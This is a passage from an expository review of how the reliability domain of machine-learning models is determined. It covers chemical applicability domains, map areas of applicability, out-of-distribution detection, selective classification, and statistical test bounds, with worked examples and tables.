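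A selector can hide such a gap because its inequalities may set a limit at only one end. MBTR's region includes every oxide with "at least 50 atoms" in the unit cell, which would admit a crystal with 500, but the largest cells in the dataset have about 80. The validation data support the claim only up to that size. Excluding the larger crystal would require an upper limit or a rule about how far a new material may lie from the tested ones.

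## Can distance from the training data or the model's own confidence mark the boundary?

Some methods give every input a score and set the boundary at a threshold score, whereas subgroup discovery describes a region in words. The score can measure the input's distance from the training data or use the model's confidence in its answer. Neither kind of score requires the correct answer, so both can screen new inputs while the model is in use.

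### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists use models that predict a compound's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Regulators sometimes accept these predictions in place of laboratory or animal tests, so they need to know which compounds a model predicts reliably. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, whose work includes harmonising chemical testing, agreed on five principles for validating such models, one of which requires "a defined domain of applicability".

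The principle does not specify a method, and chemists have developed many. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026) describes a free software library that includes 11 of them. These methods work on descriptors, the numbers that represent a compound, such as its weight or solubility in fat.

A bounding box records the lowest and highest value of each descriptor in the training data. It accepts a new compound if all its values fall within those ranges.

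Leverage comes from linear regression. Its formula is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where x holds the new compound's descriptors with a 1 in front, and X is the table of training compounds in the same form. In a linear model, h shows how strongly uncertainty about the fitted coefficients affects the prediction. The leverages of the n training compounds add up to p, the number of coefficients, so their average is p/n. Chemists commonly set the limit at three times that average, 3p/n.

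The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from the new compound to the closest training compound, or the average distance to the closest few. Kernel density estimation places a small hump over every training compound and adds up the heights of the humps at the new compound's position. The sum is high where training compounds are dense and low where they are sparse.

Suppose a model fits a straight line to ten compounds using a single descriptor. Five compounds have the values 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, and the other five have 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8 and 5.0. A new compound at 3.0 falls in the gap between the two groups, and another at 5.3 lies just beyond the upper group.

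With one descriptor, a compound's leverage is its squared distance from the training mean, divided by the sum of the squared distances for all n training compounds, plus 1/n. Here the mean is 3.0 and the sum is 26.4, so the compound at 5.3 has a leverage of 2.3²/26.4 + 0.1 = 0.30, which is below the limit of 3 × 2/10 = 0.6.

For the density, let each hump reach 0.5 in both directions, with height 1 − (distance/0.5)². At 5.3, only the training compound at 5.0 contributes, and the density is 0.64. The highest density at any training compound is 3.4. A convenient score is

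d = 1 − (density at the new compound) / (highest density at any training compound),

which runs from 0 in the most crowded spot to 1 where there are no training data nearby. At 5.3, d is 1 − 0.64/3.4 = 0.81.

| Method | Limit | Compound at 3.0 | Compound at 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 1.0 to 5.0 | inside | outside |
| Leverage | at most 0.6 | 0.10, inside | 0.30, inside |
| Nearest neighbour | at most 0.5 | 1.2, outside | 0.3, inside |
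| Density score d | below 0.97 | 1.00, outside | 0.81, inside |

The methods disagree about both compounds. The compound in the gap has the lowest possible leverage, because a straight line fitted to data on both sides is most tightly constrained in the middle. Low leverage correctly indicates a reliable prediction if the true relationship is straight. If the relationship bends in the gap, the prediction could be far off, and the ten training compounds would not reveal the error. A chemist who uses leverage therefore relies on the linear model being correct. The density score does not depend on that assumption, but it rejects some predictions that would have been good.

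### Tying density to measured error

A limit on distance is arbitrary until someone compares it with the model's errors. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for the score d in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*. They trained several types of regression model on four materials datasets and one artificial dataset, then tested them on data increasingly different from the training data.

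To judge a cutoff on d, they needed to know which test cases were "really" in the domain, and they stress that no unique definition exists. Their main definition compares the model with a naive rule that always predicts the average. For a group of cases with true values y, predictions ŷ and average ȳ, the scaled error is

E = √( Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)² ).

The naive rule has an E of 1, so a group counts as in the domain if its E is below 1. A similar test was applied to single predictions. For each model, the cutoff was chosen to best balance precision (the share of accepted cases that belong to the domain) and recall (the share of the domain's cases that the cutoff accepts). These results are for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

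| Data | Share of single cases in the domain | Single cases: precision / recall | Groups: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of atoms | 57% | 96% / 89% | 100% / 100% |
| Strength of steel | 64% | 64% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Superconductors | 62% | 62% / 100% | 100% / 61% |

For single predictions about steel and superconductors, the chosen cutoff accepted nearly everything, so it was no better than no cutoff. The same score worked better for groups. It separated good groups of steels from bad ones without error, and every group of superconductors it accepted was good, although it rejected 39% of the good ones. A single error depends partly on luck, since a model can be almost right about a strange material by chance, and averaging over a group removes most of that luck. The score therefore predicts a model's performance on many similar materials better than its performance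 on the next one.

The results for groups look somewhat better than they should. Schultz and colleagues formed the groups by sorting the cases by d, which they acknowledge could leak a little information into the test. They also measured precision and recall on the same cases they used to choose the cutoff, although tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. Being better than the average is also a low standard for a useful prediction.

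The approach has spread quickly in materials science. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) describes models for 33 properties, with each new prediction labeled as inside or outside the domain.

*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* applies the density score on a larger scale. The work function is the energy needed to pull an electron out of a material's surface. The researchers trained a random forest on 58,332 calculated values and used it to screen about 11 million surfaces. They set a stricter limit of 0.5 on the scaled error, at which the model explains about three quarters of the variation in a group, compared with none at a limit of 1. The stricter limit gave a cutoff of d = 0.97, which about 10.5 million surfaces passed.

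In a check on cases with known values, the cutoff correctly accepted 84% of all cases and correctly rejected 9.4%. These add up to 93.4%, not the 95.4% given in the paper. The cutoff wrongly accepted 0.64% of all cases, which is about 6% of those outside the domain. The check measures only how well d reproduces the researchers' chosen limit of 0.5, since there is no independent record of the "true" domain to compare it with.

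The filter will also tend to exclude the most unusual candidates, although the search was meant to find extreme materials. All surfaces in the training data with work functions above 7 electronvolts fell outside the domain. The caution is justified, because a model trained only on values from 2 to 10 electronvolts had an average error of 1.87 on surfaces beyond that range, compared with 0.12 on new materials in the ordinary test.

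### The area of applicability on maps

Environmental scientists use distance from the training data to decide which parts of a map to trust. They measure a quantity, such as the mass of a forest, at a limited number of sites. A model learns how that quantity depends on rainfall, satellite readings and other predictors, then estimates it for the rest of the map.

Meyer and Pebesma's area of applicability is based on the distance between each place on the map and the most similar training site. This distance is measured in the predictors, not in kilometres, and gives more weight to the predictors that matter most to the model. Researchers set the limit through cross-validation, repeatedly leaving out some sites, training on the others and testing on those left out. The limit is the largest distance, ignoring outliers, between a left-out site and the most similar site still in training, because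 the tests provide no evidence about places farther than that from the training data.

The boundary therefore depends on how the researchers divide the sites. If they leave out random sites, most of these still have close neighbours in the training data, so the measured error is low but applies only to a small area. If they leave out whole blocks of the map, the omitted sites are farther from the training data, so the measured error is higher and applies to a larger area. For example, *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* cites a global map of soil worms for which random cross-validation suggested that the model explained 46% of the variation, while a spatial method gave 19%.

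The same paper tests whether error estimates hold inside the area of applicability. It uses simulated forest mass in part of the Amazon basin, so the correct value is known everywhere. The researchers trained random forests with 28 predictors on four arrangements of sites, from an even spread to sites that all lay outside the mapped region, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. When the sites lay outside the region, every type of cross-validation made the map look more accurate than it was. The estimates came closer to the true error when the researchers counted only the area of applicability. The paper shows this improvement in a chart but gives no figures for it in the text. The test covered one landscape and one type of model, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

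The area of applicability marks where a model's error estimate holds, whether the estimated error is small or large. A map that explains 19% of the variation can lie entirely inside it, so users still have to check whether the error is acceptable for their purpose. The method can also miss differences that no predictor measures. If disease has thinned the forest in one valley, the valley may still match the training sites in rainfall and temperature, and the model will overestimate its trees.

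### Near the training data and still wrong

*Reliability evaluation of individual predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2024) uses a simple example to show why being close to the training data is not enough to make a prediction reliable. A classifier separates red points from blue ones and is right more than 90% of the time. One new point lies among many training points, all blue, so the answer "blue" deserves trust. Another lies in an equally crowded area where red and blue mix, so either answer could be wrong. Two more lie far from all the data, and the classifier happens to label one correctly and the other incorrectly. A distance limit rejects both distant points but accepts the one in the mixed area.

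One approach gives each input two probabilities, one that the data do not represent it and one that its neighbourhood is too mixed. The strong warning is the probability that both problems are present, and the weak warning is the probability that at least one is. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3 and the problems are independent, the strong warning is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the weak warning is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. A bank could ignore a weak warning for a small loan but take it seriously for a large one.

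These warnings use only the training data, so they are the same for every model trained on it. People can use them to check a dataset before building a model, but the warnings don't reflect differences between models. A model can fit a neighbourhood badly even if the labels there are consistent, for example because a straight boundary cuts through a curved group.

Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark to Bench*, found two kinds of failure in drug design. They replayed nine past projects with a program that proposes new molecules and uses predictive models to score them. In one project that missed its goal, the solubility target lay outside the scoring model's training range. In another, the scoring model's predictions correlated only weakly with measurements that were not in its training data. A distance check could catch the first problem, but detecting the second would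 require testing the model's accuracy. The evidence is limited because the researchers did not make the proposed molecules and judged success by predictions too.

Saria and Subbaswamy stated two requirements in 2019. Under the density principle, an input should be close to the training data, and under the local fit principle, the model should be accurate on similar examples. *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2024) turned these principles into a procedure that hospitals can use without receiving the original patients' data.

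The density check uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. It learns to reconstruct inputs like those in the training data well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual input. The local-fit check uses a second model, trained on artificial points made by adding random noise to the training examples. Each point is labeled "reliable" if the classifier is accurate enough on the nearest real examples, and the second model learns to predict these labels. The hospital receives the autoencoder and the second model, and it trusts a prediction only if both checks pass.

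On simulated data, the local check required 85% accuracy on the five nearest examples, so all five had to be correct. The density check rejected 938 of 1,200 points from a shifted group. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives both categories equal weight, was 86% on the predictions that passed and 68% on the others. Two older methods separated good predictions from bad ones much less clearly. The local check counts successes on examples the classifier was trained on, which can make the fit look better than it is.

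They also tried the density check alone on patients with multiple sclerosis. The training data included only patients diagnosed within 500 days, while most of the 202 test patients had waited longer. The researchers hid the waiting time from both the classifier and the autoencoder. The check rejected 140 patients, whose median wait was 1,476 days, compared with about 870 for those it accepted. The classifier also did better on the accepted patients. But about three quarters of the accepted patients had waited at least 563 days, which is still outside the training range. The check also rejected all five patients who were not white. Five is too few to draw a conclusion from, but any density check can be expected to reject members of poorly represented groups more often.

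### Does everything lie outside in high dimensions?

A photograph contains thousands of numbers, and with that many dimensions the idea of being "inside" the training data starts to fail. Take 1,000 training examples with independent descriptors, and draw a new example from the same distribution. Its value on one descriptor is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 values, so it falls within the training range with probability 1 − 2/1,001. For k descriptors, the chance of falling inside the whole bounding box is

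(1 − 2/1,001)ᵏ.

This is 97% for 15 descriptors, 82% for 100 and only 14% for 1,000, although nothing about the new example is unusual.

The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training points, lies inside the box, so it excludes even more. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 dimensions, new examples almost never fall within the hull. The number of training examples needed to prevent this grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Yet image classifiers label most ordinary test photographs correctly, so predictions outside the hull can still be reliable.

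This is a strong argument against boxes and hulls but a weaker one against distance, because a new example can lie outside the hull and still be as close to its nearest neighbour as the training examples are to each other. Nearest-neighbour limits and the area of applicability use this comparison.

Another reply is that real data vary in far fewer ways than their number of input values suggests, so distance should be measured in a representation with fewer dimensions. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, look for similar training examples in a neural network's hidden layers as well as in the raw input. Balestriero and colleagues also examined such internal representations and reported that new examples rarely fell inside the hull, even with only 30 dimensions. This is further evidence against using the hull, but it doesn't show whether distance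 in those layers predicts errors.

Distance is less useful when the data have many dimensions. If points are spread evenly through a cube with 1,000 dimensions, the distance between two random points typically differs from the average by only about 2%, so "near" and "far" mean almost the same thing. Distance works best with a small number of descriptors that matter for the answer. The work-function model has 15, chosen for their physical meaning. For images, developers usually use the descriptors that the classifier itself has learned.

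### What out-of-distribution detectors measure

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Most detectors reuse a trained classifier. Some measure how far an input's features, the numbers the network computes just before it assigns a category, are from those of the training data. Others flag inputs on which the classifier has low confidence.

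Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither feature distance nor model confidence can reliably establish where an input comes from. A large distance shows only that the classifier's features for the input are unusual, and low confidence shows only that the decision between the known categories was close. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

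Li and colleagues repeated the test with four classifiers trained on ImageNet and three collections of foreign images. To find the best result any detector could achieve, they trained a simple program on the features of both familiar and foreign images, although a real detector would not have the foreign ones in advance. Even this program mistook some foreign images for familiar ones or the reverse, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. Using only the most helpful features improved one standard distance method by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the features that helped with one foreign collection made detection worse on others. Developers therefore cannot choose the right features in advance if they don't know what inputs their system will receive. Li and colleagues also found that larger models, combinations of several models and training with examples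 of foreign images do not solve the underlying problem.

Their criticism concerns where an input comes from, but users of a reliability domain need to know whether the model's answer is wrong. The traffic-sign classifier may well read a French stop sign correctly, even though the sign is outside the distribution of German signs. It may also misread a muddy German sign that is inside the distribution. If its confidence on the muddy sign is low, a test of out-of-distribution detection counts that warning as a false alarm, even though the warning would be useful to the driver.

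Detecting unfamiliar inputs also detects errors when the inputs belong to a category that the classifier doesn't know. A classifier that offers only aeroplanes, cats and trucks cannot label a dog correctly, so a detector that misses the dog also misses an error. For changes in weather, cameras or countries, evaluators need to compare a detector's score separately with measured errors, as Schultz and colleagues did, before treating it as a boundary of reliability.

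### Answering only above a confidence threshold

Selective classification tries to predict errors directly. The classifier answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise it passes the case to a person or another system. The usual measure of confidence is the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any category. Write κ(X) for the confidence in input X and θ for the threshold. A threshold then has two properties:

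coverage = P(κ(X) ≥ θ),

selective risk = P(f(X) ≠ Y | κ(X) ≥ θ).

Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting selective risk against coverage at every confidence threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. If confidence is a useful guide, the error rate falls as the classifier answers fewer inputs. The confidence values need not be calibrated, because only their order affects the curve. A classifier that reports 99% when it is right 90% of the time can still rank its answers well.

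A low error rate on the test set could be luck, especially if someone tries many thresholds and keeps the best one. Geifman and El-Yaniv dealt with this in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their algorithm takes a target error rate, a permitted probability δ that the guarantee fails, and a set of labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. It sorts the examples by confidence and searches for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, so with 1,000 examples it tries about ten thresholds. For each one, it finds the error rate b that solves

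Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ/10, with j running from 0 to k,

where m is the number of answered examples, k the number of errors among them, and C(m, j) the number of ways to choose j examples out of m. If the true error rate were higher than b, so few errors would be very unlikely. Dividing δ by ten allows for the ten attempts.

Suppose the traffic-sign test set contains 1,000 images and the classifier gets 29 wrong, matching its overall error rate of 2.9%. With δ at 5% and invented results for three thresholds, the calculation gives these limits.

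| Threshold | Images answered | Errors | Measured error rate | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 12 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

With a tolerance of 3%, the classifier cannot answer every image, because its true error rate could then be as high as 4.6%. At a threshold of 0.80, it meets the tolerance and answers 90% of the images. The strictest threshold has the lowest measured error rate but a weaker guarantee than the 0.95 threshold, because only 300 images remain for estimating the error rate. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee an error rate of at most 2%, with 99.9% probability, with the classifier answering almost 60% of the images. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses.

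The guarantee covers only the average over all answered inputs, so it can hide poor performance on some of them. Suppose the 900 answers at the threshold of 0.80 are distributed as follows.

| Condition | Answered | Errors | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 760 of 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Daytime rain | 120 of 150 | 3 | 2.5% |
| Night rain | 20 of 50 | 5 | 25% |

The classifier correctly rejects most images taken in night rain, but a quarter of the answers it does give for such images are wrong. In the wet northern winter, when night rain makes up 20% of cases, coverage falls to 82% and the error rate among answers rises to 3.2%. That error rate exceeds both the tolerance and the guaranteed limit. The guarantee does not apply here because it covers only inputs from the same distribution as the test images.

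Confidence can also miss inputs far from the training data. Shahbazi and Asudeh report that methods based on the model's own certainty failed to flag inputs like the two distant points in their example. Distance and confidence are therefore more useful together, because low confidence can flag inputs in mixed regions and distance can flag some unusual inputs that the classifier labels confidently. Neither score will reveal when a classifier is confidently wrong about an input close to its training data.

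### Deciding before the input arrives

Some decisions come before there is any input to score, such as whether a hospital should buy a system or whether a driver should set out on a rainy night.

| Type of boundary | What a user can know in advance | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Written region with measured errors | Which conditions to avoid, and the error rate in the tested ones | The effect of conditions that nobody recorded |
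| Distance limit | The verdict on any compound or place whose descriptors are available | The verdict on an input that does not exist yet |
| Confidence threshold | Coverage and average error for the tested mix of inputs | Whether the next input will get an answer |

In chemistry and mapping, distance can be as useful for planning as a written region. A chemist can calculate the descriptors of a compound before making it, and a forester can see the area of applicability on the map before relying on any part of it. Both can also run the model in advance and check its confidence. In the work-function study, researchers could sort millions of surfaces this way without producing any samples.

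A traffic-sign classifier can score a photograph only once the car is approaching the sign, so the scores are useful only if the car has a safe response to a refusal, such as slowing down or alerting the driver. To plan a journey, the driver needs a description in words of the conditions in which the classifier often refuses to answer. Operators can write one by recording the conditions at each refusal. In the example, the driver could learn before leaving home that the classifier refuses 60% of images taken in night rain.

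## How much evidence does a claim about a domain need?

The 60% refusal rate in night rain comes from only 50 images, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 70%. A claim that an error rate stays within a tolerance is also uncertain when it rests on few tests. Evaluators can quantify this uncertainty by calculating how high the true error rate could still be, given the number of tests and errors.

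### Testing one condition

Suppose a classifier gets a share p of the inputs in some condition wrong. An evaluator tests it on n inputs from that condition, choosing each at random and independently of the others. The chance of seeing no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, 299 tests in a row produce no error slightly less than 5% of the time. After 299 clean tests, the evaluator can therefore claim an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. This means that a classifier with a true error rate above 1% would pass such a test less than one time in 20. In general, n clean tests support the upper bound

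1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. A tolerance of 3% requires 99 clean tests, and a tolerance of 0.1% requires 2,995.

If the model does make errors in the tests, evaluators can use the Clopper-Pearson bound. For k errors in n tests, it is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm solves the same equation for each confidence threshold, with a smaller probability in place of 5%. Each error the evaluator allows increases the number of tests needed.

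| Errors found | Tests needed to support "at most 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The evaluator has to choose a row before testing starts. Someone who plans 299 tests, sees one error and continues to 473 tests gives the classifier two chances to pass. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% then passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

For 1,000 traffic-sign images with the error rates from the earlier example, the bounds are as follows.

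| Condition | Images | Errors | Measured error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 800 | 8 | 1% | 1.8% |
| Daytime rain | 150 | 6 | 4% | 7.7% |
| Night rain | 50 | 15 | 30% | 42% |

With a tolerance of 3%, the test supports a claim only for clear days. The result for daytime rain is inconclusive, because a classifier with a true error rate of 2% would still make six or more errors in 150 tests about 8% of the time. For night rain, 50 images were too few, because the upper bound on the error rate would have been 5.8% even if the classifier had read all of them correctly.

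These calculations require random draws from the condition, so someone has to define it precisely enough to draw from. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, ask for a description in words of how a person could collect one random sample at a time, including details such as the camera's resolution. They call a test set "sufficiently representative" only if testers draw it at random from a source defined this way, after training is complete.

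### From one condition to a million cells

A domain usually combines several attributes. Each combination of values, one per attribute, is called a cell. Ten attributes with four values each produce 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. At 299 clean tests per cell, an evaluator would need more than 313 million labelled inputs. Even at one input per second, the evaluation would take almost ten years.

Merging cells reduces the number of tests. With two values per attribute instead of four, there are only 1,024 cells, which need about 306,000 tests. But the bound for a merged cell applies to the average over all the conditions in it. If "rain" covers both drizzle and downpours, and nine tenths of the test images show drizzle, 299 tests without a failure provide little evidence about downpours. Merging therefore assumes either that the classifier performs about equally well across the merged conditions, or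 that these conditions occur in the same proportions in use as in the test.

Another option is to test combinations of only a few attributes at a time. Software testers use a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values for any t attributes appears at least once. With t = 2, the example has 45 pairs of attributes and 16 combinations of values for each pair, or 720 combinations. Each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen tests are enough to cover them all.

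Combinatorial testing assumes that failures depend on only a few conditions at once. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* supports this assumption with studies from 1999 to 2004, in which one or two parameters caused most software failures and nearly all failures involved at most six. A typical fault might appear only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2, and testing all pairs of parameter values would find it. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) proposes covering arrays for testing vehicle perception and recommends adding random tests, because some faults may depend on more conditions than the array covers in combination.

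This evidence from ordinary software doesn't transfer well to classifiers. A conventional program with such a fault usually fails every time the combination occurs, so one test exposes it. The traffic-sign classifier correctly reads 70% of signs in night rain, so a single test of that combination would probably miss the weakness. *TestifAI* (2026) adds that covering arrays cannot predict how a model behaves when many disturbances act together.

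Coverage also depends on how testers define the attributes. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must divide continuous quantities, such as brightness, into a limited number of values. In *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, testers can treat each altered picture as one value or list the type and strength of the alteration as separate attributes. Separate attributes allow a shorter list of tests, but that list covers only some of the full combinations. *M³-Test* therefore judges a short list by how many of the failures in the complete set it finds.

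Evaluators can combine the pairwise approach with the binomial bound. In a balanced design, 4,784 tests provide 299 for each of the 720 pairwise combinations, because every test counts towards 45 of them. But each bound averages over the other eight attributes. A combination of six values appears only about once among the 4,784 tests, so evaluators could easily miss a weakness that requires all six.

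Evaluators can also ignore the cells and draw test cases according to the operating profile. Then 299 tests without an error support an overall error rate of at most 1%, however many cells there are. This assumes that the profile is right and that the average error rate is what matters.

### Averages and every-cell rules

A low overall error rate only loosely limits the error rate in any one cell. If the overall rate is e and a cell makes up a share s of use, the rate in that cell can be as high as e/s. With an overall rate of 1%, the model could have an error rate of 10% in a cell that makes up 10% of use, and it could fail every time in a cell that makes up 1% or less.

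An evaluator can rule this out by requiring every cell to pass its own test. This rule needs no correction for the number of cells. If one cell has a true error rate above the tolerance, the domain passes only if that cell passes, which happens less than 5% of the time. A correction is needed if the evaluator drops the cells that fail and declares the rest to be the domain, because each bad cell then has its own chance of being included. If 1,000 cells all had error rates just above 1%, about 50 of them would pass 299 tests without an error. To keep the chance of admitting any bad cell at or below 5%, the evaluator can divide the 5% by the number of cells. With the example's 1,048,576 cells, this raises the requirement from 299 to 1,678 error-free tests per cell, or about 1.76 billion in total.

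The every-cell rule can also reject good models. A classifier with an error rate of 0.1% is ten times better than a 1% tolerance requires, but its chance of passing 299 tests without an error is only 74%. If the domain has ten cells, the chance that all of them pass is about 5%. To avoid this, an evaluator needs either more tests per cell, with some errors allowed, or fewer cells.

The choice depends on the consequences of failure. If every misread sign does about the same harm, the average determines the total harm. A rare but dangerous condition needs a separate test, and evaluators can reserve the every-cell rule for such conditions.

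### Predicting performance from an operating profile

Once evaluators know the error rate in each cell, they can predict the average under a profile they never tested. If wᵢ is the share of cell i in the new conditions and uᵢ is the error rate measured there, the prediction is

expected error rate = Σ wᵢ uᵢ.

In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) tested this on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. Three quantities describe each situation: the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), the time it starts moving (0 to 10 seconds), and the distance to the goal (0 to 50 inches). They counted harmless failures separately from collisions.

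The robot succeeded in 90.35% of 100,000 simulations with values spread evenly over these ranges, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and hit the obstacle in 5.47%. Harmless failures occurred only when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or less, because the robot had learned to wait for it to pass and then ran out of time. Collisions occurred only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away.

The researchers divided each range into ten parts, giving 1,000 cells, and predicted the results for four new sets of conditions. In one set, all goals were 30 to 50 inches away. This range made up 40% of the original tests but contained all the collisions, so the predicted collision rate rose from 5.47% to about 13.7%. In another 100,000 simulations for each set, the observed rates were all within two percentage points of the predictions.

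The predictions were less accurate when the new values were not evenly spread. One likely reason is that the situations within the cells had changed, although the shares of the cells were correct. In two of the new sets, the speeds followed a bell curve around 3 inches per second, and the researchers changed any negative speed to zero. As a result, the obstacle didn't move at all in more than 40% of the cases in the slowest group of cells, while the original tests had spread the speeds there evenly between 0 and 1.

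The study also had advantages that few real projects have. Three known quantities almost completely determined the outcome, and simulations were easy to run. Even so, each cell contained only about 100 tests on average, so a cell with no failures would support a bound of about 3% on the failure rate. O'Brien and colleagues left calculating such bounds to future work, along with the extension to tasks such as image recognition, where the listed conditions never describe the input completely.

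Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed a version for classifiers in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They estimate the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input from actual use. Their cells are small regions of similar inputs, and for each region they estimate how often its inputs occur in use and what share of them the classifier gets wrong. They aim to make each region small enough that all its inputs have the same correct label. A program can then create slightly altered inputs and check the classifier's answers without a person labelling each one.

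They combine the profile with these small alterations because a test that follows the profile can miss errors that a tiny change to an input would trigger, while a test of tiny changes doesn't show how often users will meet the affected inputs. For photographs, the profile is the hard part, since engineers have to estimate how likely each kind of picture is.

Dong and colleagues also distinguish their work from tests meant to find as many errors as possible. Such tests are useful for improving a model, but they oversample difficult inputs by design, so their error rate doesn't estimate the rate in use.

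### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper attaches an upper error bound to each answer while the system is running. The bound has to cover errors from the model's general limits, poor input quality, and use outside the intended scope.

Developers first list conditions within the intended scope that might make an input harder to classify, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. The system must be able to measure each of these "quality factors", for example with a rain sensor or a small neural network that recognises rain. The developers then run the classifier on labelled examples and train a decision tree to predict, from the quality factors alone, when the classifier will be wrong. The tree is a series of questions, such as whether it is raining heavily and whether it is dark. Each path through the questions ends in a "leaf", a group of inputs for which the classifier has a similar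 error rate.

Next, the developers run the classifier on new examples that represent the intended scope. They count the errors in each leaf and calculate an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen level of confidence. Because they did not use these examples to build the tree, the choice of leaves cannot bias the bounds downward.

A separate check estimates the probability that an input is outside the intended scope. It can use fixed limits, such as GPS coordinates within Germany, or the input's similarity to the development data. If the leaf's bound is p and the out-of-scope probability is q, the combined bound is p(1 − q) + q, as in the stop-sign calculation by Kläs and colleagues.

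In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) evaluated a wrapper on German traffic signs. They had 1,307 series of about 30 images, each series taken as a car approached a sign. They used 522 series for training, 392 for calculating the bounds and 392 for the final test. The collection had no record of the weather, so they artificially added nine kinds of disturbance, including rain, haze, dirt and motion blur. For the bounds and the final test, they chose realistic combinations of these based on historical weather data and German street locations.

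A car sees the same sign several times, so the system took a majority vote over the images seen so far. In series of ten images, the classifier misclassified 7.89% of individual images. Voting reduced the average error rate to 5.57%, and the error rate after the tenth image was 3.69%. The tree also used information about the series, such as how many earlier answers agreed with the vote.

Each leaf had to contain at least 200 examples, and the researchers calculated the bounds at 99.9% confidence. The lowest bound on the error rate was 0.72%, and it applied to 65.9% of cases. The system could therefore identify a large share of cases in which its answers were much more reliable than average. For a wrapper that considered only one image at a time, the lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to roughly half as many cases.

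The high confidence level requires more examples. Even with no errors, a leaf with 200 examples cannot have a bound below 3.4% at 99.9% confidence, and a bound of 0.72% needs at least 956 examples. But high confidence is useful because a tree with up to eight levels of questions can have 256 leaves. At 95% confidence, around 13 of those bounds could be too low, compared with less than one at 99.9%.

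The 0.72% figure depends on treating the images as independent. The researchers made 28 versions of each series with different weather and took ten images from each version, so more than 100,000 images came from only 392 series. If all the images of a sign tended to be right or wrong together, the number of independent tests would be closer to 392, and even a perfect result would only support an upper bound of about 1.7% on the error rate at 99.9% confidence. Different weather adds some information, so the appropriate bound probably lies between these figures. The final test used other signs and found no evidence that the wrapper underestimated the error rates. This is reassuring, but the test covered only the same kind of artificial weather.

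The study didn't test the scope check, because all the images came from within the intended scope. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied a wrapper to blood cell classification and left out the scope check for the same reason. The two evaluations support the bounds for inputs within the scope, but provide no evidence that a wrapper detects inputs outside it.

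The bound can also jump suddenly at the boundary between two leaves. In an example from *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres can fall into a different leaf from one at 15.1 metres and get a very different bound. Both bounds can be statistically correct as averages over their leaves. Of the smoother alternatives tested in the study, combinations of many trees were the most promising, but they were harder for people to interpret and took longer to compute.

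### Why there is no guarantee for every input

All these bounds apply to groups, but a patient would prefer a guarantee for someone exactly like them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how close a method can come to such a guarantee without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

Some methods predict a range instead of a single number, for example that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 points. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for the others.

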